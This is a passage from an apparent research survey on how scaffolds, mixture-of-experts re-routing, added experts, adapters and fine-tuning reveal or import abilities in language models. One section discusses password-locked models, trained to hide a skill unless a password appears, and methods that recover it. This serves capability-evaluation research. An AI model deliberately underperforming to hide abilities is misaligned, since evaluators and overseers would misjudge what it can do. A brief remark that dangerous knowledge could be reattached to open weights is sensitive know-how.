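The tips are the same for every problem and contain no answers, so GPT-5.2 still had to solve the parts. Knowing the right split was also not enough by itself. A version of the tips adapted for direct calls lowered the overall score to 28.6%, apparently because the model lost track of the parts when handling them all in one chain of thought. Mathematics was an exception, where the direct call with tips scored 37.0%, better than the scaffold with tips. Zhang and Khattab also note that a language model wrote the tips, so models can evidently recognise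 a good split when they see their own kind of mistakes.

The results without tips better show what GPT-5.2 can do by itself. It chose bad strategies in two of the five subjects, although the scaffold allowed good ones. This fits the claim that managing calls is a bottleneck, but it also means that a suitable scaffold was not enough for the model to manage them well. Running the same tips on the full benchmark of 2,500 problems would rule out tuning to particular problems, but it would not show where the split came from, since the larger benchmark has the same structure.

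### Proofs that the model checks and rewrites

The next system divides the work by role instead of dividing the problem. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) applies it to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants must write full proofs for six problems. The same model fills every role, without web search, code or other tools.

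The model first writes a solution, and is told to give a sound partial result if it can't find a complete proof. A second call reviews and improves this draft. The next call has the model act as a strict grader and check the proof line by line. It lists critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, which are steps that may be true but aren't properly justified. An optional call removes unfounded complaints from the list. The model then revises the proof and returns it to the grader. The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious faults keep appearing.

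The system solved five of the six problems, all but Problem 6, with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this as 85.7%, although five of six is 83.3%. The higher figure would match 36 of the competition's 42 points.

The baseline is stronger than a single call. MathArena, a project that tests models on new mathematics competitions, had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the most promising one for human graders to score. GPT-5 did best with 38.1%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro with 31.6% and Grok-4 with 21.4%.

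This suggests that criticism and revision help more than sampling, but the two methods may have used very different numbers of calls. Even a run in which the first improved draft passes every check takes seven calls, so 32 calls would cover at most four such runs, and hard problems need many rounds of revision. Huang and Yang also repeated the whole procedure an unstated number of times to get a correct solution, so nobody can tell from their results how MathArena's method would have done with the same number of calls.

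Their explanation for the gain is still convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens in one call, and it almost always used them all on the first draft. Each of MathArena's 32 attempts would face the same kind of limit, and adding more attempts would not raise it. A revision, however, starts from the previous draft with a fresh allowance of tokens. This difference between chaining calls and repeating them makes the gain a good example of composed ability. Huang and Yang did not measure how much each step contributed, so the extra reasoning in the second call might account for a large part of the gain.

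An earlier version of the experiment shows that a system can appear to need human help when it only needs more computation. At first, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved Problems 1 and 2, two of its five successes, only with hints to use induction and analytic geometry. Huang and Yang later got solutions without the hints by using more computation.

A later competition provides better evidence, because the designers could not have tuned their system to its problems and an outside group ran the test. After Huang and Yang had published their code, MathArena ran it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students. The system scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. The comparison again did not match the cost of running the system to that of running the model alone.

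### Google's AI co-mathematician

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger system from Google DeepMind. A coordinating agent discusses the problem with a mathematician and divides the project into parallel lines of work, each with its own coordinator. These coordinators can start other agents to search the literature, write and run code, or attempt proofs, and all the agents share a file system. The program enforces some rules, so the model can't ignore them. For example, a coding agent can't finish until its tests pass and a reviewer approves the code.

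Epoch AI tested the system without human help on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems written by professors and postdocs. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%), the highest score at the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it is built on, had scored 19%, or about nine problems. The system solved three problems that no earlier system had solved, and missed two that others had solved. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves, and Google's developers saw neither the problems nor the work in progress.

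The score is therefore credible, but the 29-point difference has several possible sources. Zheng and colleagues attribute it to the parallel lines of work, the reviews and the tools, but they did not test the system with any of these removed. The test conditions also differed. Epoch usually tests models in its own small scaffold, with Python and a strict token limit, while the co-mathematician had 48 hours per problem and no limit on tokens or calls. It could also pass proofs to Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, which may have supplied some of the ability instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

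Zheng and colleagues also tested the system on 100 unpublished research problems, where it clearly beat single calls to both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think. Three of the problems suggest why. In a problem about tilings, the system translated the main question into a form a standard logic solver could handle, while the single calls tried theory alone. In a problem in representation theory, it looked up the exact statements of theorems that the single calls had misapplied. In the third, reviewers found logical errors that the system then corrected. The first two cases depend on imported tools and knowledge, although the model still had to work out how to use them. The third looks more like a composed ability.

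Reviews can also fail when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, because repeated revision sometimes produces a version whose errors the reviewer no longer detects. This is worse than an ordinary imperfect verifier, since each revision is another attempt to pass the same check. Huang and Yang's loop could have the same weakness, because five checks by one model offer little protection against an error that the model can't detect. They report that their grader seldom missed critical errors, but they did not measure how often it did.

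The system's results are even harder to attribute when a mathematician is involved. Marc Lackenby used it to settle an open question in group theory. The system had produced a proof that a reviewer agent rejected, but Lackenby recognised a clever strategy in it and knew how to fill the gap. The result shows what he and the system could do together, so it can't be credited entirely to the model or the system.

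### Many guesses at a visual puzzle

*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that works mainly by producing varied answers and choosing well among them. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-2, a predecessor of the games in ARC-AGI-3, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and gets two guesses. The puzzles are hard because many rules fit the examples but fail on the new grid.

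For each puzzle, the system collects up to 29 candidate answers. Some calls present the grids as text, some present them as images, and some prompt the model to write code. If the early candidates agree, the system stops there to save money. Otherwise, three judge calls each process the reasoning behind all the candidates and pick a first and second choice. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one, and the two answers with the most points become the system's guesses.

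ARC Prize ran the system on its semi-private puzzles, where it scored 72.9% at $38.99 per puzzle, a record at the time. Land compares this with 54.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro and 54.0% for Gemini 3 Pro. His system uses models from both OpenAI and Google, so its score can't be attributed to the latent ability of a single model. Two models that each solve half the puzzles would together solve three quarters if their successes were independent. Real models tend to fail on the same hard puzzles, so the true figure would be lower, but combining the two may still explain a good part of the gain. Testing one model with the same budget of $39 per puzzle would separate the effect of combining models from that of the rest of the design.

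Land tested one part of the system, the judges, against a majority vote over the same candidates. On the public puzzles, the judges solved seven more test grids and accounted for 13% of the total cost. The set has 120 puzzles, so this gain adds at most about 6 percentage points to the score. Unlike a majority vote, the judges can pick a correct answer that only a few candidates reached. But most of the system's lead over a single model probably comes from the number and variety of the candidates.

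### The designs that failed

Developers usually try several designs before they publish one, which can inflate the score. If a team tries 20 equally good designs on the same 48 problems, and each design has a 40% chance of solving each problem, the best will score about 53% by luck. Testing the chosen design on new problems removes this effect. Developers could not tune on the problems behind the co-mathematician's FrontierMath score, Land's score on the semi-private puzzles or MathArena's result on the university competition, but they could have tuned on those behind the 65.6% on LongCoT-mini.

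A fresh test still doesn't measure how much work it took to find a design that succeeds, and that work should be counted when measuring an elicitation gap. Land spent several months on his system and tested its main ideas on earlier models before the final models existed. He reports that detailed templates for how to reason made the candidates more alike and lowered the score, as did asking the model to refine its earlier answers.

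Refinement worked very well for Huang and Yang but not on ARC-AGI-2. A likely reason is that a grader can find a specific mistake in a proof, whereas a wrong rule for a puzzle may fit every example. Refining such a rule only commits the model further to a bad idea. Someone who had tried only refinement on ARC-AGI-2 could have concluded that scaffolds make these models worse, and stopped about 19 points short of what a different design achieved.

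## Trained additions around a frozen core, including mixture-of-experts

A scaffold controls the text that goes into a model and what happens to its replies. Someone who has the model's weights can also change what happens inside the model, for example by redirecting its internal processing or attaching newly trained parts. Several of these methods use mixture-of-experts, an architecture found in many current models, so it helps to distinguish a model's original experts from those added later.

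### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

In an ordinary transformer, each layer contains a feed-forward network that processes every token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several such networks, called experts, and a router. Let *x* be the list of numbers that represents a token at that point. The router multiplies *x* by a trained matrix *W* and adds a constant *b* for each expert, which gives one score per expert:

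*s* = *Wx* + *b*

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores and takes a weighted sum of their outputs:

*y* = Σ *g*ᵢ *E*ᵢ(*x*), where *g*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / Σ exp(*s*ⱼ)

Both sums cover only the chosen experts, so the weights *g*ᵢ add up to 1. Here is a small case with four experts and *k* = 2. Each expert outputs a single number here, although in a real model it outputs a list of thousands.

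| Expert | Router score | Weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | not chosen | (10) |
| 4 | −1.0 | not chosen | (1) |

The layer's output is 0.73 × 4 + 0.27 × (−2), or about 2.4. The numbers in brackets are what experts 3 and 4 would have produced, which the model never computes.

Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 48 mixture-of-experts layers with 128 experts each. It runs only eight experts per layer for each token, so it uses 3.3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters per token. Each expert only transforms a token's numbers within one layer, so a user could not consult it separately as a specialist. Developers usually train the experts together with the router and the rest of the network. Experts trained this way are part of the core model, so a test of the bare model already includes them.

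### How well routers choose

A router can choose eight experts out of 128 in about 1.4 trillion ways, and training gives it little information about most of these combinations. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that training measures the error that results from the experts that ran, so it can adjust their scores, but it never computes what the other experts would have contributed. Developers add a separate penalty to spread the work evenly, but this penalty depends on how often the router uses each expert, not on which expert would have been better for a particular token.

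To see whether better choices exist, they took the models' own correct solutions. At each token, they replaced the router's choice in one layer with each of 32 other sets of the same number of experts, and recorded how much probability the model gave to the next token in the solution. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on hard mathematics problems, the choice made almost no difference for 79% of tokens. But on the 7% where the alternatives gave the next token an average probability of 50% or less, the router's choice gave it 40.2%, and the best of the 33 choices, including the router's, gave it 60.6%. The same pattern appeared in three other models.

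On difficult tokens, the router's choice was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% for a random pick, but it was in the top ten 37% of the time, compared with 30%. This doesn't mean that the router is worse than chance, since its choices seem to be middling and rarely the best. Finding the best one requires knowing the next token of a correct solution, so the 20-point difference is an upper limit that nobody could reach in normal use.

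Yoon and colleagues then retrained only the last layer's router, which holds less than 0.001% of the parameters, on about 2,000 correct solutions. This slightly raised pass@k on competition mathematics for two models. At least part of the difficulty is therefore in how the models use their experts, although the small gain doesn't suggest a large hidden ability.

### Re-routing at test time

Other methods leave every weight unchanged and adjust the router's scores while the model is running. In the example above, adding 0.6 to expert 3's score raises it from 0.5 to 1.1, so expert 3 replaces expert 2 and the layer's output changes from 2.4 to about 5.7. The difficulty is knowing which scores to raise.

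Li, Li and Zhou (2025), in *C3PO*, use questions with known answers as a guide. Their most accurate version works as follows:

1. An embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can compare them, finds the three most similar questions in a reference set. The reference set contains only questions that the core model answers correctly.
2. The program changes the routing weights in small steps so that the model gives the known answers to those three questions with more confidence. It takes ten steps and adjusts only the last five layers, at the last token of the prompt.
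3. The model answers the new question with the adjusted weights.

On six multiple-choice benchmarks, this raised OLMoE's average accuracy from 69.9% to 79.2% and DeepSeekMoE's from 66.4% to 74.4%. Putting similar reference questions and their answers in the prompt, which requires no access to the weights, raised accuracy to 73.7% and 69.5%. The labelled examples alone were therefore enough to get about 40% of the improvement for each model.

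Li and colleagues also report an upper bound of 85.2% for OLMoE, obtained by adjusting the routing towards the correct answer to the test question itself. They describe their method as reaching about 93% of this bound, but the unmodified model already reaches 82% of it, so the method closes about 61% of the remaining gap. The bound is also weak evidence of latent ability, because the procedure uses the correct answer to find a routing that produces it. A useful control would be to adjust the routing towards a wrong answer. If that worked equally well, the bound would mainly reflect the answer supplied to the procedure rather than the model's ability.

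Two other groups tested C3PO and found much smaller effects. In *Rewiring Experts on the Fly*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave it 100 reference examples per benchmark, and it lowered the average score of two of three models. In *Routing by Analogy*, Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) found that it raised OLMoE's score by 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lowered it by 3.0 on the science questions of GPQA. Li and colleagues had reported a gain of 7.7 points on MMLU. Both groups used smaller reference sets and were promoting their own methods, so their results don't refute the original ones, but the large gains still lack independent confirmation.

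Su and colleagues' method, Rewiring, adjusts the routing so that the model better predicts the prompt and whatever it has written so far, and repeats the adjustment every 128 tokens. It uses no reference examples. Lyu and colleagues' method, kNN-MoE, builds a memory from labelled examples before the test. For each token in those examples, it stores the router's input and a set of routing scores that would have helped the model predict the correct token. During the test, it finds the stored input most similar to the current one and blends the stored scores with the router's own, giving the stored scores more weight the closer the match.

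| Method | Labelled examples per test | Change in average accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| C3PO, original results | 2,000 to 16,000 | OLMoE +9.3, DeepSeekMoE +8.0 |
| C3PO, re-run by the Rewiring team | 100 | OLMoE +0.8, DeepSeek-V2-Lite −2.8, Qwen1.5-MoE −1.9 |
| Rewiring | none | OLMoE +2.6, DeepSeek-V2-Lite +2.7, Qwen1.5-MoE +1.9 |
| kNN-MoE | varies | OLMoE +0.7, GPT-OSS-20B +0.6, Qwen3-30B-A3B +0.7 |

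The benchmarks differ between rows, so only the two middle rows are directly comparable.

Rewiring is the clearest case of revealed ability here, since nothing enters the system except the prompt and the model's own text. Its gains are modest given that it needs about four times as much computation as a plain call, slightly more than sampling three answers. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a majority vote over three ordinary answers did better than rewiring on both mathematics tests and only half a point worse on general knowledge. The result also depends on which layers the program adjusts. Four other ways of choosing them all scored slightly below the unmodified model on the same benchmarks.

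Su and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-20B on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, letting it answer each problem up to eight times. Re-routing raised the number of problems solved by majority vote over eight answers from 23 to 25 out of 30 in one year and from 21 to 24 in the other. But the number of problems with at least one correct answer fell from 27 to 26 in one year and stayed at 26 in the other. Re-routing made the model more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not help it solve new ones, although differences of two or three problems could be luck.

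C3PO and kNN-MoE are mixed cases. The new routing uses only what the experts already contain, but the labelled examples add information about which answers are right. When Lyu and colleagues put five similar examples in Qwen3's prompt instead, its average score rose by 1.5 points, twice the gain from kNN-MoE. The longer prompt lowered accuracy for the other two models. Retraining only the routers on the labelled answers lowered the average for all three models, by 0.7 to 3.2 points, so changing the routing doesn't reliably help even when the right answers are available.

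### More experts, or different ones

*Elastic MoE* (2025) reports that a mixture-of-experts model can run slightly more experts at once than it did in training without losing performance, but that performance drops quickly beyond that, because the experts have only learned to work in small groups.

Small changes in the number of active experts do make the model's answers more varied. *Dynamic Experts Search* (2025) finds that with different numbers of active experts, the model has about the same accuracy but solves partly different problems, and it uses this variety in a search guided by a verifier. *Certain Head, Uncertain Tail* (2026) gets variety by choosing at random among the experts for which the router's choice is uncertain. These methods are a form of repeated sampling, so they too need a good verifier, and luck may again explain part of the difference between settings.

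Re-routing can also reduce the number of tokens a model uses. In *Routes of Reasoning* (2026), raising or lowering the scores of experts associated with particular kinds of reasoning cut token use by a median of 30.4% across four models and four benchmarks, while accuracy fell by at most 0.5 points. The reduction came mainly from suppressing experts linked to planning. The models still planned, but then finished the answer instead of starting another round of checks. When a test has a fixed token budget, using fewer tokens per attempt leaves room for more attempts.

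### New experts on a frozen model

Much larger gains are possible when someone trains new parts. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, developed a way for organisations to add abilities to a shared model without showing anyone their data. They began with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each organisation then does the following:

1. It copies the model's feed-forward networks, which turns each layer into a mixture of two experts, the original and the copy.
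2. It freezes the original expert and the attention parts, which combine information from different tokens. It trains only the copy, on 50 billion tokens of its own data.
3. It also trains one new row of the router's matrix *W*, which determines the new expert's score. The row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the organisation's documents, so that similar text will score highly.

The trained experts can be combined without further training. A program places them side by side and stacks their router rows into one router. This works because every expert was trained to work with the same frozen original. With four experts, the combined model averaged 46.7%, compared with 38.8% when the researchers trained the experts without the frozen original and 36.9% for the original model alone.

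The full version has eight experts, including the original, and runs four at a time. After brief router training on public data, it averaged 52.4% over 31 tasks, up from the original model's 42.4%. That is a relative gain of about 24%, well below the 41% in the paper's headline. The mathematics score rose from 8.2% to 48.5%, and the code score from 1.1% to 17.2%.

Nearly all of the gain in mathematics and code is imported from the new data. A separate copy of the whole model, trained on the same mathematics data, scored 53.1% on the mathematics tests by itself. The gain also depends on the new experts. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news and stayed about the same on unrelated tasks. A smaller part of the gain may be composed. On nine common multiple-choice tests, the combined model scored 70.8%, while the original scored 68.7% and no model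 trained on a single new dataset beat the original. But the combined model uses 20 billion parameters per token instead of 7 billion, so the extra computation could explain this difference.

Freezing the core doesn't seem to hurt performance much. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues started from a stronger model, trained it a little further, and then added one expert for mathematics and one for code. The resulting model averaged 52.8%, while a version whose whole network was trained with the same training budget averaged 49.8%. The version with added experts needs about 2.5 times as much computation per token it produces.

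### Adapters, side networks and memories

An adapter is a much smaller addition. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *M* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

*M*′ = *M* + *BA*

If *M* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, the two together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many. Training changes only *A* and *B*, so removing them restores the original model exactly.

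*Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) describes a way to combine several adapters with a router. The researchers train one adapter per subject by reinforcement learning on answers that a program can verify. They then freeze these adapters and use each one to generate sample solutions in its own subject. They use those solutions to train a shared router and another set of adapters in the attention layers. Because this last stage trains the system to choose an adapter rather than to reason, it needs only a limited number of samples.

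The source of an adapter's gain is harder to identify than the source of FlexOlmo's. An adapter trained on new facts adds them to the model, but one trained with reinforcement learning may partly reveal an ability the model already had, because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model itself produced. As a comparison for kNN-MoE, Lyu and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on the same labelled examples that kNN-MoE used. The average score rose by 3.5 points for Qwen3, 0.4 for OLMoE and 0.6 for GPT-OSS-20B. Training an adapter is therefore not guaranteed to show what a model can do.

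Two related structures leave the core's weights unchanged. A side network is a small trained network that reads the frozen model's internal numbers and corrects its output. A retrieval memory stores examples that the model can use during a call. kNN-MoE applies this idea to routing, while the older kNN-LM method looks up similar passages and mixes the words that followed them into the model's predictions. In both structures, the trained parameters or stored examples are imported, but the model's own processing determines how useful they are.

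### Combining whole models

Mixture-of-Agents is an ordinary scaffold that doesn't need access to weights, despite its name's similarity to mixture-of-experts. Several complete models answer the same prompt, a second layer of models receives all those answers and writes new ones, and after a few layers one model writes the final reply. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) tested three layers of six open models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges which of two replies is better. The combination scored 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 51.3% for WizardLM 8x22B, one of the six models, on its own.

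The combined system made more than a dozen calls for each reply, so its gain over one call could come from the extra calls rather than the mixture of models. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested this with Self-MoA, which samples one strong model several times and combines the results. Self-MoA beat the mixture on many popular benchmarks, especially when the models in the mixture differed in quality.

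A majority vote among different models can be more or less accurate than relying on the strongest one. Suppose a strong model is right 70% of the time, two weaker ones are right 50% of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority of the three is right only 60% of the time, worse than the strong model alone. If the weaker models are right 65% of the time, the majority is right 74% of the time. A majority of three samples from the strong model would be right 78% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 70% if the model made the same mistakes every time. Mixing is therefore worthwhile when the models are about equally good and make different mistakes.

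The two methods differ in what they show about latent ability. The gain from Self-MoA is composed, since every call goes to the same model. In a mixture, any help from the other models is imported from the core model's point of view. Newer versions can import more. *Differentiable Mixture-of-Agents Incentivizes Swarm Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a trained router that chooses which agents to use, and it gives some of them a calculator, Python and a search engine.

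### Methods that go on to train the core

Some methods turn an existing model into a mixture-of-experts but don't keep the original fixed. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2022) copy a model's feed-forward networks to make a set of identical experts, then continue training the whole network. The upcycled models clearly outperformed the originals, and the additional training used about half as much compute as the original training.

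*Branch-Train-MiX*, by Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), trains separate copies of a model on different subjects, such as code and mathematics. It then merges them into one model, using the copies' feed-forward networks as the experts and averaging the remaining weights, and trains the merged model further so that it learns to route tokens. Starting with specialised copies is more efficient than starting with identical ones, but a later paper, *Sparse Upcycling* (2024), cites evidence that this advantage shrinks as training continues.

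Either procedure changes the core model itself, so the elicitation gap as defined here doesn't apply. A high score from the new model shows that the original weights were a good starting point for training, but it is much weaker evidence of what they could already do.

### What access to the weights adds

With ordinary access to a company's model, an outsider can change the prompts, tools, number of calls and other models involved. The weights allow a much wider range of changes:

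| Change | Access | Data | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-Agents | ordinary access | none | a dozen or more calls per reply |
| Re-routing | weights | none, or labelled questions | four to six times the computation of a plain call |
| Adapter | weights, or a company's fine-tuning service | about 1,000 labelled examples | an hour or two on one GPU for OLMoE |
| New expert, as in FlexOlmo | weights | 50 billion tokens | about 2,000 GPU-hours |
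| Sparse upcycling | weights | a large general training set | half the cost of the original training |

The figure for a new expert is a rough estimate. Shi and colleagues trained the public model on a trillion tokens in three days with 512 GPUs. At the same speed, training on 50 billion tokens would take about 1,800 GPU-hours, and somewhat more with two experts per layer. A university laboratory or a small company could afford that, although collecting 50 billion tokens on one subject may be harder than paying for the computation.

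Access to the weights adds modified versions of the model to the set of scaffolds *S* in the definition of the elicitation gap. Every earlier scaffold remains available, so with the same budget the gap can only stay the same or grow. Most of the growth seems to come from new data. Re-routing without labelled examples added two or three points, while a new expert helped raise a mathematics score from 8.2% to 48.5%.

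A bare-model test of an open model can therefore be accurate about the published weights and still be a poor guide to what someone could build with them. For example, a developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model does badly on questions about it, but someone who had that material could train an expert or an adapter on it and add that to the model. FlexOlmo doesn't show how well this would work for dangerous knowledge, because its experts learned subjects such as mathematics, news and creative writing.

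The set *S* still needs a limit, or it would include training a new model and ignoring the old one. A tester who wants to know how much the published weights contribute could train the same expert on a much weaker core. If the two systems had similar scores, most of the ability would have come from the expert's training data.

Once a model's weights are published, people can also apply methods invented later. OLMoE came out in September 2024 and C3PO seven months later, so tests at OLMoE's release could not have measured C3PO's gain, whatever its true size.

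## Tests of where the gained ability comes from

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) uses translation to show the difference between revealing an ability and supplying one. If a model's French improves when a prompt asks it to imitate a professional translator, the model must already have known the words. If the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the words may have come from the dictionary. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and they count a prompt as reasonable only if it does not supply the ability. Most additions to a model are somewhere between these two prompts, so it takes an experiment to find out how much they supply.

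### Abilities that researchers planted

Researchers can start with a model whose hidden ability they already know about. Greenblatt and colleagues trained several 7-billion-parameter models to do well on a task only when the prompt contained a password, and to answer like a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to restore the full performance without the password. The main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining faults in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

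Fine-tuning on correct answers recovered nearly all of the hidden performance in code, mathematics and MMLU, but fell well short in explaining faults. For tasks with long answers, a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, perhaps because its one-letter answers contain much less information than full solutions. When the answers came from an older Llama model that was often wrong, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many examples were used.

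Testers who can recognise a correct answer but have none to show the model can train it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when it succeeds. This recovered most of the hidden performance in code and in explaining faults. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution by chance, so there was little to reward.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) compares fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which both leave the weights unchanged. Steering adds numbers to the model's internal processing while it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The comparison also includes a second kind of locked model, which is harder to unlock. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both kinds of model and steering failed. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the second kind, so a tester limited to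 prompts would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can use it, and finds that combining methods seems to help.

These results apply to ordinary models only if natural blocks resemble planted ones, which there are good reasons to doubt. A locked model only has to detect whether the password is present and switch between two ways of answering. This may be why examples from one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. A model that fails at long tasks because it loses track of earlier results probably has no such switch. Greenblatt and colleagues also gave most of their models extra training in the hidden skill, which could make it easier to find than a skill a model learned incidentally. The lock also seems fragile, since fine-tuning on the weak model's own answers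 slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks.

They tested one of these worries with very small models that had the lock from the start of training instead of having it added afterwards. On a toy task of applying simple functions in sequence, these models needed two to four times as many examples to unlock, but still only a small number.

A block that researchers plant in a model is also always in its weights, whereas the harness held GPT-6 Astra back on ARC-AGI-3. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method covers only abilities that a prompt could bring out, so it can't show what a model would do with tools or a scaffold.

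Tests with planted abilities mainly measure how often a method misses an ability that is present. To tell whether a method reveals an ability or teaches it, testers also need to measure how much it helps a model that lacks the ability. The weak model that the locked one imitates would be a natural choice. If one example restores the locked model's performance but barely changes the weak model's, the example probably didn't teach the skill.

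### How much an addition can hold

Another approach is to make the addition too small to contain the ability. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports training only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model with only general pretraining and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap required training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

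If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of plain text. The parameters were selected at random, so their positions carry no information about the task. Everything the model learned from the training examples therefore has to fit into those 1,600 bits, so most of what it needs to do the task must already have been in the other weights. The argument is much weaker at the 95% level, because 10,000 parameters hold 20 kilobytes, enough for a short program or several pages of notes.

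The answer to a four-option question takes two bits, so a 1,600-bit update could store the answers to 800 questions. The bit count therefore doesn't prove that the update only activated an ability that was already complete. Testing on new questions rules out stored answers. Part of the gap may also be due to format.

Whoever picks the training examples also decides which of the model's many possible behaviours the update will select, and a good choice may take very few bits. The instruction "use breadth-first search" has 24 characters, or 192 bits, but it may be the whole insight a model needs to solve a maze. Limiting the number of bits that come from outside therefore doesn't limit how useful that information is.

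*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) made the update even smaller. Its method is a version of LoRA that builds the added matrix from the strongest patterns in the model's own weights, mixed using fixed random numbers. Reinforcement learning trains only a short list of multipliers that many layers share. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on six mathematics tests.

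| Trained parameters | Size at 16 bits each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40.3% |
| 13 | 208 bits | 50.1% |
| 196 | 3,136 bits | 53.2% |
| 6,272 | about 100,000 bits | 53.8% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | about 122 billion bits | 55.2% |

Training just 13 parameters produced about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model. The comparison is imperfect because the scores for the untrained and fully trained models come from another group's experiments. The baseline is also unclear for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Morris and colleagues say that training 13 parameters raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, but their results table puts the untrained model at 88.2%, which would leave a gain of less than 4 points.

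They also found that the training method changes how large an update needs to be. With 13 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 91% on GSM8K and supervised training on written solutions reached 83%. Their explanation is that a written solution contains a lot of wording that doesn't matter, and nothing in the training data separates it from the parts that do. A reward adds at most one bit per attempt, but that bit is about whether the answer was right. The smallest successful update is therefore only an upper limit on how much information the model needed, because a better training method may need a smaller one.

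Some of the ability that a tiny update brings out could also be memory of similar problems rather than reasoning. Qwen models needed fewer updated parameters than Llama models on GSM8K, and Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining.

### Measuring what the model learned

The number of parameters shows how much an update could hold, but not how much the model learned. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the learning itself. Before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the correct answer, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave to that answer. For *n* examples,

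EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *n* × *L*

Here ℓᵢ is the surprise at example *i*, and *L* is the trained model's average surprise at new examples. EDL (excess description length) grows when the model needs many examples before it predicts well.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start by guessing, which gives a surprise of 2 bits per question, and both end at 0.5 bits, which means they give the right answer a probability of about 71%. The first model drops to 1 bit after one example and to 0.5 after two, so its total is 2 + 1 + 998 × 0.5 = 502 bits. Subtracting the 500 bits that 1,000 questions would take at the final 0.5 bits each leaves an EDL of 2 bits. The second model keeps guessing for 600 examples and then drops straight to 0.5 bits. Its total is 600 × 2 + 400 × 0.5 = 1,400 bits, so its EDL is 900 bits. The two models would have matching scores before training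 and matching scores after it, but the first evidently needed only a hint about what the task was.

Donoway and colleagues report two experimental checks. When they shuffled the training labels at random, EDL fell to nearly zero, as it should when there is nothing general to learn. When they taught a model a skill such as multiplication before training it on a task that used the skill, it needed 10 to 100 times less information than without the earlier training. The second check is more convincing because the researchers added the skill themselves and know that only one version of the model has it. *Bits That Count* (2026) reports the same difference between eliciting and teaching across several model families and tasks, including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions.

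EDL also includes what a model learns about the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL depends on the training method too, and their analysis covers supervised training but not reinforcement learning. Because EDL measures what a model learns in training, it doesn't apply directly to a scaffold around fixed weights.

### A correct answer among thousands

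A related dispute is whether reinforcement learning gives a model new reasoning abilities or makes it more likely to use those it has. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models solved more problems with a few attempts at each, but the original models overtook them with many. They concluded that the training mostly made the model favour solutions it could already produce.

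Training can cause this crossover by making a model more consistent but less varied. Suppose the original model has a 5% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on 70% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63% of the problems and the original model 5%. With 100 attempts per problem, the original model solves 99% and the trained model 70%.

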